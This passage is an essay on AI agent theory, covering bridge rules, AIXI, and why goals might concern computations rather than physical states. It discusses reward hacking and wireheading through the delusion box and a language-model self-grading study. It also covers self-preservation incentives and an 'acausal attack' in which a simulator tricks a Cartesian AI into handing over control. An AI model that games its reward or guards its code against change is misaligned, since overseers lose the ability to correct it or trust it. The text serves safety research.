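# Utility functions over physical states or over computations, and the problem of bridge rules

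## How an ideal agent forms beliefs and goals

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information, forms beliefs and acts on them. Its goal is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. This does not specify what an outcome is. Suppose engineers give a program the goal of making paperclips. The program searches for the best theory of the world and arrives at a theory of quantum fields, which consists of values at every point of space and time and equations for how those values change. No term in the equations stands for a paperclip, so it is unclear what the program would maximise.

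The obvious fix in this case is a rule that sorts field configurations into those that contain paperclips and those that don't. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue that such a rule has the same defects as one that the standard theory of ideal agents already needs to connect physics with what an agent sees. They reach the unusual conclusion that goals should concern the computations a universe carries out rather than its physical states. Their argument assumes a good deal about how an ideal agent forms beliefs, and most of those assumptions come from one idea about simplicity.

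### Beliefs as weighted programs

A hypothesis here is a complete candidate description of the world, usually a computer program that outputs predictions. The description length of anything is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. A million 1s in a row have a tiny description length, because a one-line program prints them all. Reproducing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program close to a million bits long.

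The simplicity prior turns length into probability. Before any evidence comes in, a hypothesis $h$ with a program of $\ell(h)$ bits gets the weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

so each extra bit halves the weight. Ten extra bits cost a factor of about a thousand. Five hundred extra bits cost a factor of $2^{500}$, a number with 151 digits. (For the weights to add up to no more than 1, no program may be the opening stretch of another.) Evidence $D$ then changes the weights by Bayes's rule, which multiplies each one by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened:

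$$w(h \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(h)} \, P(D \mid h)$$

*Bridge Collapse* (Rob Bensinger, 2014), an essay on what goes wrong with agents of this type, gives a toy example of the arithmetic. A machine exchanges bits with its surroundings and considers four hypotheses: the surroundings always return 0, always return 1, echo the bit they receive, or reverse it. Each hypothesis starts at 25 per cent. The machine sends a 1 and receives a 1, which rules out "always 0" and "reverse" and leaves the other two at 50 per cent each.

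Now suppose that the programs differ in length, with 2 bits for each of the constant hypotheses and 3 bits each for "echo" and "reverse". Their weights are 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which normalize to probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. After the same exchange, "always 1" has probability 2/3 and "echo" has 1/3. If the machine next sends a 0 and receives a 0, only "echo" survives, despite its longer program. When hypotheses give probabilities instead of definite predictions, the agent's beliefs shift more gradually. A hypothesis then makes up for one extra bit of length each time it gives the actual observation twice the probability that its rival gave.

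Program lengths depend on the programming language, which seems like a serious problem. The usual answer is that a translator program of fixed size can convert any general-purpose language into any other, so changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the theory and prospects of machine intelligence, note that theorists often treat this constant as irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice.

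### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff built a general method of prediction on this prior in 1964. Solomonoff induction keeps every program that could be producing the data, gives more weight to those that are shorter and have predicted the data better so far, and predicts the next item in the sequence by a weighted vote. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence with Occam's advice to prefer the simple one. Averaged over all computable environments, no method makes fewer prediction errors. No computer can run it, however, because finding the shortest program for some data requires knowing which programs ever finish, and no general procedure can determine that. Rathmanner and Hutter also remark that from a purely utilitarian standpoint only the predictions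 matter, not the models behind them. That view is reasonable for a forecaster but less suitable for an agent with a goal about paperclips, because two programs can predict the same future observations while implying different numbers of paperclips.

AIXI adds action. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as a combination of Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent outputs an action, the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ (a rule from everything seen so far to the next action) that does best on average over all computable environments $\nu$:

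$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the description length of the environment $\nu$, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ in that environment. Learning needs no separate term, since a policy may react to every observation. Curiosity needs no separate term either, because AIXI explores exactly when the information is likely to bring more later reward than exploring loses.

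Two features of the formula matter for the paperclip question. First, AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that it gets the highest average reward under the simplicity weights, not the highest reward in each environment, so anything that distorts the weights distorts the agent's choices. Second, the reward is part of the input. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expects people to supply it so that they can dictate to the agent what is good. AIXI maximises the sum of these numerical rewards, and its formula does not refer to paperclips or anything else in the world.

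AIXI is uncomputable too. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm, and only "limit-computable", which means that a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right answer but never signal that they have settled. Hutter's cut-down version, limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, needs computation time of the order of $t \cdot 2^{l}$, which is infeasible for any interesting $l$. Theorists still use AIXI as a benchmark. Genewein and colleagues call it the best current formal account of machine intelligence in the limit, and they think training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as a rough, resource-bounded approximation to AIXI's predictive half.

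### The Cartesian agent and its bridge rule

Kosoy and Appel call Hutter's set-up the Cartesian framework, a name that alludes to Descartes's separation of mind from body. They define it by two assumptions: the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate it with a man named Alexei who plays a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can model the whole game in his head without having to model himself.

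AIXI is an extreme Cartesian agent. It considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to environments that can contain universal agents. Bensinger's objection is more practical. An anvil that falls on a robot ends its observations, and a Cartesian agent has no hypothesis in which its observations end. A commenter on the essay replied that the agent could still represent the anvil as an event after which reward becomes permanently unavailable. Bensinger granted this, but doubted that such patches would produce an agent that understands its own hardware.

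A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its own observations, and a theory of physics alone doesn't do that. For example, a toy universe might consist of a row of a thousand cells, each black or white, with a short law for how the row changes from one moment to the next. A program that runs the law outputs the whole row at every moment. An agent in this universe has a single sensor, at cell 412, which gives a 1 when the cell is black. The agent has to predict the sensor's output, which can't be determined from the law and the complete state of the row alone. The program needs another line that reads cell 412 and outputs 1 if it is black. An agent with its sensor at cell 77 is subject to the same law but needs a different line.

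That extra line is a bridge rule, which translates the states of a physical theory into other terms. An observation bridge rule translates them into an agent's sensor readings. In a universe like ours, it has to locate a camera among the quantum fields and turn the field values there into pixels. Kosoy and Appel add a translation in the other direction, which turns a command to a robot arm into a change in the fields. Modern physics gives no observer a privileged place, so the laws don't include either translation. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that for such an agent "the laws of physics are not a valid hypothesis" unless the translation is added. The translation makes the program longer and so lowers its prior weight, which is where Kosoy and Appel's objections to the Cartesian framework start.

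The term "bridge rule" has a precursor in the philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Science*, Ernest Nagel (1961) asked what it takes to reduce one science to another, using heat and mechanics as an example. The gas law of Boyle and Charles states that $pV = kT$, where $p$ is pressure, $V$ is volume and $T$ is temperature. From Newton's mechanics and some assumptions about molecules, one can derive $pV = 2E/3$, where $E$ is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. But the term "temperature" doesn't appear in the mechanics, and a valid deduction can't introduce a term that its premises lack, so deriving the gas law requires a further postulate, $2E/3 = kT$. Nagel called the requirement for such links the condition of connectability, and the requirement that the laws of the reduced science then follow the condition of derivability. The links are called "rules of correspondence" or "bridge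 laws" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*).

Nagel argued that the kinetic theory of gases cannot be tested by experiment until some rule ties its notions to things an experimenter can measure. Kosoy makes the same point about physics and cameras. Nagel also asked what kind of statement the temperature postulate is. It doesn't follow from the meaning of "temperature", and depending on how one sets out the theory, it is either a convention or a factual hypothesis that further measurements could refute. A rule from fields to pixels can clearly be refuted, because the camera can show something other than what the rule predicts, but it is much less clear what observation could refute a rule from fields to paperclips. A standard objection to Nagel, that many different physical systems can realise the same property, also applies here. Human and octopus brains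 both realise pain, and a paperclip may be steel, brass or plastic.

### What a utility function can take as its input

If the paperclip program runs a factory and has a camera above the tray where finished paperclips land, the engineers still have to decide what its utility function scores.

Designers can have the agent score its observations, for instance by counting the paperclip shapes in each camera frame. AIXI's sum of rewards is a special case of this, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations. Writing a function that recognises a paperclip in an array of pixels is not trivial. But the pixels mean the same under every hypothesis, and each hypothesis already predicts them, so nothing further has to connect the goal to physics. The drawback is that a photograph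 of a tray full of paperclips, taped in front of the lens, scores as well as the real tray.

The function can instead score physical states, taking the state of the universe and returning the number of paperclips in it. The photograph then does not raise the program's score. A Cartesian agent can have a goal like this too, as Bensinger conceded in the discussion under the essay, so the choice of what to value is separate from the choice of where to put the agent. But one hypothesis may describe the state as a configuration of quantum fields, another as a collection of particles, and a third as something no physicist has yet thought of. Each hypothesis has its own ontology, the basic things and states it uses to describe the world, and the function needs a rule for finding the paperclips in each ontology. Such a rule is called a value bridge rule. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem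 what an agent should do in an ontological crisis, when it discovers that its goal presupposes an ontology different from the real world's.

Kosoy and Appel propose that the utility function should score computations, so its input is a record of which programs the universe runs and what they output. For an agent that wants diamonds, they suggest, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics that defines "diamond". The engineers at the factory would write a program that simulates metal wire in enough detail to say what a paperclip is, and the score would depend on whether the universe runs that program and with what results. On this view, a tray of steel paperclips counts because the behaviour of the steel carries out the steps of the simulation. The photograph does not carry out those steps, so it does not count. A computer that ran the same simulation with no wire nearby would seem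 to count as well, though few people who order paperclips want that. Kosoy and Appel accept the general principle that value attaches to the computations physical processes carry out, whatever those processes are made of. They therefore need to define when a universe runs a given program, since the utility function has no other input.

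## What it costs to translate physics into observations

Kosoy and Appel's objection to goals about physical states depends on their case against bridge rules. They first argue against the observation bridge rule, whose length affects what an agent believes about everything else, including physics.

### Cai and the coloured tiles

Rob Bensinger gives a small example in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). An agent called Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next four patches. Cai supposes that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey and changes by fixed laws that depend only on the tiles next to it. Cai also supposes that it is the black tile in the middle and that the four patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and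 east, in that order.

Most of the data are regular. The south patch is always cyan, the west patch is always yellow, and the east patch alternates between magenta and yellow. The north patch is yellow every time except the third, when it is cyan. Bensinger describes two hypotheses that explain this exception differently.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The north tile must then actually have been black at the third moment, so the laws must allow tiles to turn black and change back. Under A, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

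Hypothesis B keeps only the first of these laws, so neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. This makes the physics simpler but the bridge more complicated, because the bridge needs the same colour code plus a clause that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. On this hypothesis, the grid followed its usual law at the third moment, and Cai's eyesight caused the odd observation.

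Both hypotheses fit what Cai has seen, but they describe different worlds. The upper-left tile is white in A and grey in B. Under A's laws, the next four patches after one step are CYCM again, and the grid then keeps alternating between two states. B's grid develops differently, and eventually the colours Cai sees differ too.

A simplicity prior depends only on the total length of the laws and the bridge. Suppose A takes 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B takes 18 and 24. Then B is 8 bits shorter and starts out 256 times as probable. If the clause about northern greys had been 16 bits longer, A would have started out 256 times as probable instead, and Cai's opinion about the laws of its world would have changed only because its own eyes took more bits to describe.

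Bensinger warns against setting the complexity penalty on bridges too low. An agent could then believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too high, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations, because the bridge can then be one trivial line. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger adds that designers who treat physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses as separate categories may set the wrong penalty for one of them. But an agent with no link between what it perceives and what it believes would record colours and never use them. Designers also can't safely write in one fixed bridge, because they aren't certain how the agent's sensors relate to physics, and its hardware may change.

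Some readers of the essay about Cai thought that ideal agents don't need to be given a bridge. One commenter said that Cai could write either hypothesis as a program that just outputs colours, and that its predictions would be the same however the program was divided up. Another said that AIXI will look for its own bridge, a function $f$ that locates the machine it runs on and returns the machine's input, and that it will then predict $f(S(t))$, where $S(t)$ is the state of the universe at time $t$.

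The commenters are right that nobody has to supply AIXI with a bridge, since any program that outputs the right pixels contains one. The second commenter also noted that the function $f$ might be "the electric field at these points", which still has a value after someone has smashed the machine. Many versions of $f$ agree while the hardware works and differ once it breaks, so experience with working hardware can't show which is right. Kosoy and Appel don't deny that a Cartesian agent can find a bridge, but they object to how many bits it takes and how those bits affect the agent's other beliefs.

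### A short theory with a long translation

The length of a Cartesian hypothesis is roughly a sum:

$$\ell(h) \approx \ell(\text{laws}) + \ell(\text{starting state}) + \ell(\text{bridge})$$

In the toy universe with a row of a thousand cells, the bridge is short. It takes about ten bits to name cell 412 and one more to specify that black counts as 1. In a universe like ours, it takes about 270 bits to name one cubic metre of observable space by its coordinates, and about 60 more to name one second since the Big Bang. The program still has to find the sensor inside that cubic metre and convert the state of its electrons into pixel values. A cleverer program might identify the camera by its features instead of its coordinates, but it would need a definition of a camera in terms of fields.

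Kosoy told Filan that physicists apply Occam's razor to elegant theories such as quantum field theory, while the translation from fields to what a camera shows is "something monstrous". Kosoy and Appel think this bridge rule probably takes a longer program to write than the laws of physics themselves. That is a judgement, since nobody knows the shortest program for either, but it is plausible because the known laws are compact and a camera is a complicated object with no special place in them.

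If they are right, a Cartesian agent has a weaker reason to trust its simplicity prior. People favour simple hypotheses because they expect the world to follow simple laws. But if the laws take 500 bits and the bridge takes 2,000, most of the complexity penalty comes from the bridge. A rival theory whose laws are 50 bits longer will still have a higher prior probability if its bridge is 60 bits shorter, just as Cai may prefer the worse physics because it goes with the better bridge.

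Kosoy and Appel concede that the state of the universe may take far more bits to specify than the bridge does, but they reply that learning the state is not especially puzzling once an agent knows the laws and the bridge. They are more troubled by the agent's initial beliefs. A bridge from a random clump of dust to a stream of observations is about as long as one from a robot's computer. So before it has any data, the agent considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust as a robot. It needs a lot of data to sort out all such possibilities, although it could have ruled out the dust by reflecting that dust does not run its program.

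### A towel over the camera

Suppose an AI has a good hypothesis, made up of ordinary physics and a bridge rule, and someone throws a towel over its camera so that every pixel goes black. Kosoy asked Filan to consider a variant in which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and from then on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has a different value. A scientist would dismiss this variant at once, because it would be very contrived for the laws of nature to depend on whether one camera is dark.

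For a Cartesian agent, the variant takes very little extra code. The agent's hypothesis already includes the bridge, so the program has a list of pixel values for each moment and only needs to check whether they are all zero. If the whole exception takes 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. A hypothesis without a bridge has no pixel values, so the same exception would have to describe, in terms of fields, what a camera is, which camera is meant and what counts as darkness at its sensor. If that takes 300 bits, the variant's relative weight is about $10^{-90}$. Both bit counts are invented, but the difference between them comes entirely from whether the program has a list of pixel values.

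The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the towel lands, so by Bayes's rule nothing the agent sees before then changes their relative odds.

This variant alone adds a doubt of only one in a million, but similar variants add more. Suppose 12 of its 20 bits describe the trigger and the other 8 describe the change in physics. Many other changes could follow the same trigger, and all of them together can weigh as much as $2^{-12}$, or about one in 4,000. The first black frame refutes only the variants that predict an immediate visible change. It does not refute variants triggered by the second black frame or by an all-white one.

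Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be very uncertain about what follows any event that is simple to describe in terms of observations. "Very" may be too strong for an event that takes a dozen bits to describe. Still, the agent's doubts are concentrated on what follows moments that have no physical significance, and an agent that weighs enormous rewards against small probabilities could act on those doubts.

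### Theories of where the agent came from

The theory of evolution explains why people exist, and people count this in the theory's favour. They can then use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent can't count it in a theory's favour that the theory explains the agent's existence, because the agent treats its own existence as given.

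A Cartesian agent cannot use its own existence as evidence about the universe. Suppose the chance that anything like the agent ever arises is one in ten on one theory of the universe and one in a million on another. An agent that regards itself as part of the universe can treat "I exist" as evidence, which by Bayes's rule multiplies the odds for the first theory over the second by 100,000. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are programs that send observations to an agent that already exists, so each hypothesis gives "I exist" a probability of 1 and the odds do not change.

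Kosoy made a stronger claim to Filan, that for a Cartesian agent, whatever happened before it existed is not even defined, but this seems to go too far. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) lists several programs that could predict what a certain person will type next. One of them simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then reads off the typing, so it contains a past that includes evolution. Xu thinks this program may be shorter than one that starts from the present Earth, because the early universe is simpler to describe. A Cartesian agent can therefore come to believe in evolution because evolution makes for a shorter program and predicts fossils. It can also learn about its origins by looking inward. Bensinger notes, in the essay about Cai, that people who long to become parents could infer from this alone that they may have evolved. However, a Cartesian agent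 never favors a theory for making an observer likely to exist.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post on making predictors of this type safe, calls the missing step the "anthropic update", meaning an adjustment of one's beliefs for the fact that somebody has fed this particular data to a Solomonoff inductor. Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) calls this unreasonable, because anything that draws conclusions about our universe is part of it, yet Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer. Wyeth came to think that an outsider might be able to exploit this gap.

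### Simulations with shorter bridges

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how the inhabitants of a simulated universe could manipulate a simplicity prior. Such a prior depends on a program's length but not its running time, so a very short program can simulate a universe for billions of years. Some of these universes will contain intelligent beings. They may work out that someone elsewhere is using a simplicity prior to make an important decision, and that the prior includes programs that simulate their universe and read an output from some place in it. If they control a place that a short program would read, they can write there whatever the decision-maker's camera is about to show. That program will then predict the camera perfectly for as long as they want it to.

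Xu roughly estimated how long such a program would be. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. To the shortest version, Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might produce intelligent life and 2 for the instruction that reads the output. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. Xu thinks it takes at least a million bytes to single out one important decision that someone makes with this particular prior.

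Kosoy and Appel connect the argument to bridge rules. They imagine a superintelligent Cartesian AI called Kappa in our universe, and an agent called Mu in a hypothetical one. Mu runs a simulation of Kappa's surroundings and records the results in something easy to describe in the terms of Mu's physics. Kosoy's example, in the interview with Filan, is the local counterpart of electron spins. Kappa then has two hypotheses that fit its data equally well. The true one has a long bridge from quantum fields to camera pixels, and the false one has a short bridge that reads the spins. If the false hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, and $L$ is the length of the true one, then the odds in favour of the false one are

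$$\frac{2^{-(L-100)}}{2^{-L}} = 2^{100} = (2^{10})^{10} \approx (10^{3})^{10} = 10^{30}$$

Kappa is practically certain that it lives in Mu's simulation. To overcome these odds, the true hypothesis would have to assign twice as much probability as its rival to what Kappa observes, a hundred times over. Mu prevents this by copying reality faithfully in the simulation.

Mu changes the predictions at a moment it chooses. Kosoy suggests that Kappa might then expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it does not. Kappa makes the replacement, and when the wonderful thing never happens, the hypothesis is refuted, but Mu's program is already in charge. Filan described a version in which Kappa never discovers the error, because it expects any disobedience to be so disastrous that it never tests the prediction. An AI that only makes forecasts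 is also vulnerable, since a forecast can lead people to do something irreversible. Kosoy and Appel call this kind of manipulation an acausal attack, because Mu has no causal contact with the universe it influences.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for years and then lies need not be longer than one that never lies. It would be longer if the lie were a separate instruction, as in the case of the towel. But the program Xu describes contains only the laws of the simulated universe and a rule for reading the output. The inhabitants of that universe decide to lie, so the lie adds no bits to the program.

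Whether the attackers' bridge would be shorter is less clear. Christiano argued that it would be, about five years after the original post, in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. If our physics were the Game of Life, a data file on Earth would be a jumble of cells that encodes the magnetism of a moving hard drive, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. A civilisation that wanted a program to read its message could instead write it in star-sized clumps of matter, or in the most energetic events in the universe. Christiano conceded that the ordinary camera has some advantages because it comes earlier in history, when there are fewer other things for a program to pick out, but thought they were small.

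The critic in that discussion answered that the beings can't know which feature of their world the program reads. Suppose they know everything about the program except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help them choose. Guessing all 80 correctly takes about 127 bits of luck, more than the 100 bits Mu was supposed to save. Christiano replied that most of the possible output rules read nothing that anyone could control, so the beings can ignore those and aim at many of the others at once. The size of the saving, and whether there is one at all, therefore depends on guesses about what unknown civilisations would know and want.

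Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before but still has many reservations. A commenter on his post expects it to fail when someone tries to formalize it, and adds that it may not apply to the approximations a real robot would have to use. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the part about Solomonoff induction contributes little and that a more general argument can replace it, which would mean that long bridge rules are not the underlying cause of the problem.

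*Some problems with making induction benign* gives some support for this. It argues that even an inductor that regards itself as part of the universe would face a risk from aliens who build many copies of it and feed them the same data. The aliens could do this without simulations, by keeping real planets as zoos. Kosoy and Appel accept that acausal attacks remain possible against the agents they propose. They claim only that, without a bridge penalty, the false hypothesis no longer has overwhelming odds in its favour.

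### Whether the agent can simply learn its bridge

The main objection to all this is that a few hundred bits is not much to learn. Write $M(x)$ for the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a stretch of data $x$, and $\nu(x)$ for the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Because $M$ is a weighted sum that includes the true hypothesis with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, it can never fall below that share of $\nu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

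$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + K(\nu)$$

The left side is the agent's total surprise, in bits. However long the agent lives, this total is never more than the surprise of someone who knew the truth from the start plus the length of the true hypothesis. If the bridge accounts for 300 bits of that length, it adds at most 300 bits of surprise over the agent's whole life, and a single camera frame can hold millions of bits. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. In their version, Solomonoff induction needs to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to do as well as any thousand-bit predictor.

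They answer first that practical learning methods come with weaker guarantees. Their example is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They cite a result by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy for the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, and take it to imply that the time needed for good performance grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. This seems to overstate the growth. The usual form of the bound limits the total loss to a multiple of $\sqrt{HT}$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about which machine is best and $T$ is the number of rounds. The average loss per round then shrinks like $\sqrt{H/T}$, so $T$ only has to grow in proportion to $H$ to keep that average below a fixed level. Their other point about practical methods is easier to defend.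 There are more long hypotheses than short ones, and an agent that has to test more hypotheses needs more computing time.

Their password game is a better example. An agent has to enter a password of $n$ binary digits. It gets a reward if the password is right, and otherwise it gets nothing and may try again. The correct hypothesis is only about $n$ bits longer than a description of the game, but each wrong guess rules out just one password. With 20 digits the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, and each further digit doubles the number. A short description can therefore take a very long time to learn when the agent has to act to get its evidence. Most of a bridge rule is probably not like a password, though, because each frame from a working camera counts against a great many wrong rules at once.

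Kosoy and Appel's reply about rare mistakes is stronger. Data quickly eliminate the hypotheses that predict badly. The few that remain agree almost everywhere, so the evidence that could separate them arrives slowly, and it may arrive only when a great deal is at stake. The inequality limits the agent's total surprise but doesn't account for how much harm each surprise does. Kappa satisfies it even though it predicts its camera without error for years, is badly wrong once, and recovers as a predictor after it has handed control to Mu.

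One possible safeguard is to have the agent hold back whenever plausible hypotheses make different predictions. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning uses this idea, requiring a learner to either predict accurately or admit that it doesn't know. But the agent needs a threshold for what counts as plausible. If the true hypothesis is 500 bits longer than a malign one, the threshold would have to include a hypothesis that the agent considers $2^{500}$ times less likely than its favourite. A threshold that low would also include an enormous number of absurd hypotheses, so the agent would hardly ever act.

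The objection may also be right because some Cartesian agents might learn to stop thinking like Cartesian agents. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* proposed letting an agent refer to its own source code using few bits. A hypothesis could then replace the long description of a camera with an instruction to find where this code is running. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI can't discover such a hypothesis by itself, because AIXI is uncomputable and its source code would be infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its code might discover one, which would relieve some of the problems. Kosoy still expects an agent that starts out with this view of itself to have some advantages, and adds that anyone who analyses a Cartesian agent should allow that it may end up with hypotheses very different from the ones its designers had in mind.

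## Goals about objects the agent may never see

The owner of a paperclip factory wants paperclips to exist, including the ones that go straight into a sealed warehouse without a camera. A utility function over observations can't express this, because it can only reward signs of paperclips, and a capable agent has many ways to produce those signs. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that should put one apricot on a plate while a person watches and presses a reward button. The system could make a fake apricot that fools the person. It could also seize the button, change what the button's signal does when it arrives, or take over the reward channel. The design works while the system can do none of these things and has to provide a real apricot to get the reward, but it starts to fail as the system becomes more capable.

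### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step $t$ the environment sends out an observation $o^{e}_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. A photograph taped over the lens is a crude version of $d_t$ that gives the same frame whatever is on the tray.

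Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI. The first maximises reward. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the existence of a delusion box, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show full reward is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays full reward for honest work. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

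$$p > 1 - p(1-\bar r), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields half the maximum reward, the agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 90 per cent of the maximum, the agent needs to be about 91 per cent sure. An agent that has tried the box a few times will easily be that confident.

The second agent uses its observations to check whether it has reached its goal, much like a program that looks for paperclips in camera frames. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If real success takes 30 steps and a convincing fake takes 10, the box is worth trying once its probability exceeds $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box, because it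 learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. This agent is little help to the factory owner, who wants paperclips.

An agent with a delusion box may still be harmful. The reward-maximising agent overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, such an agent will, under reasonable conditions, behave just like one whose sole aim is to preserve its code. It already gets full reward at every step, so the only remaining threat to that reward is a change to its code.

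Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple version of this on two small language models. "Wireheading" usually means tampering with the measurement of success, and is named after experiments in which rats kept stimulating their own brains through electrodes. The models answered a question and then graded their own answer. When the grade served as the reward in training, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of the summaries was about 0.05. When the outside measure was the reward instead, the model reached about 0.20. The inflation is unsurprising, since training reinforces whatever raises the reward and the model could write the reward itself. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right, which suggests that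 an agent can take a false reward and still do some of the task.

### Hibbard's remedy

Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model. Let $h$ be the history of the agent's actions and observations, $q$ the model it has learned from them, and $z$ a possible history of the model's internal states. Then

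$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The function $u_q$ scores what happens in the environment, and the agent uses its observations only as evidence about that. An agent that has taped a photograph over its own lens has a record of doing so in $h$. It knows that the frames are no longer evidence about the tray, so they don't raise its estimate of the number of paperclips.

Hibbard's example has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each on or off. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is on if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was on, except that one time in a hundred the result is flipped. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent earns a point whenever it correctly names the value of "the environment variable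 that is not observed".

The agent spends a training period working out the rules. Its observations mostly repeat every seven steps, which two on-off variables can't produce because they have only four combinations. The simplest explanation has a third variable, which the phrase in the utility function can now refer to. While the box is off, the agent always knows $r$, because it saw the same value in $s$ one step earlier. With the box on, it has to rely on the cycle, and each unseen step has a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance, so its guesses gradually become no better than coin tosses. It therefore leaves the box off. In a second example, the agent has to match a visible variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It earns 0.875 points per step by watching and 0.5 by using the box.

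The agent observes the world here only because the world is partly random. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would see no value in observing it further. This doesn't weaken the argument, because that agent wouldn't gain anything from the box either.

Formally, Hibbard's agent still has a utility function over its own history, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* counts his proposal as a special case of its general theory of such functions. Hibbard says that his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, because their agents score only observations, while his also takes actions into account. His agent can tell from its history when it switched the box on, and can use its model to work out what follows.

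Scoring physical states is not enough by itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found Hibbard's argument convincing and gave a short formal version of it. They split the state of the world into a delusion $d$, which is whatever the agent has done to its reward signal, and an inner state $\check{s}$, which is everything else. If the utility function ignores $d$, the value of an action $a$ is

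$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s})$$

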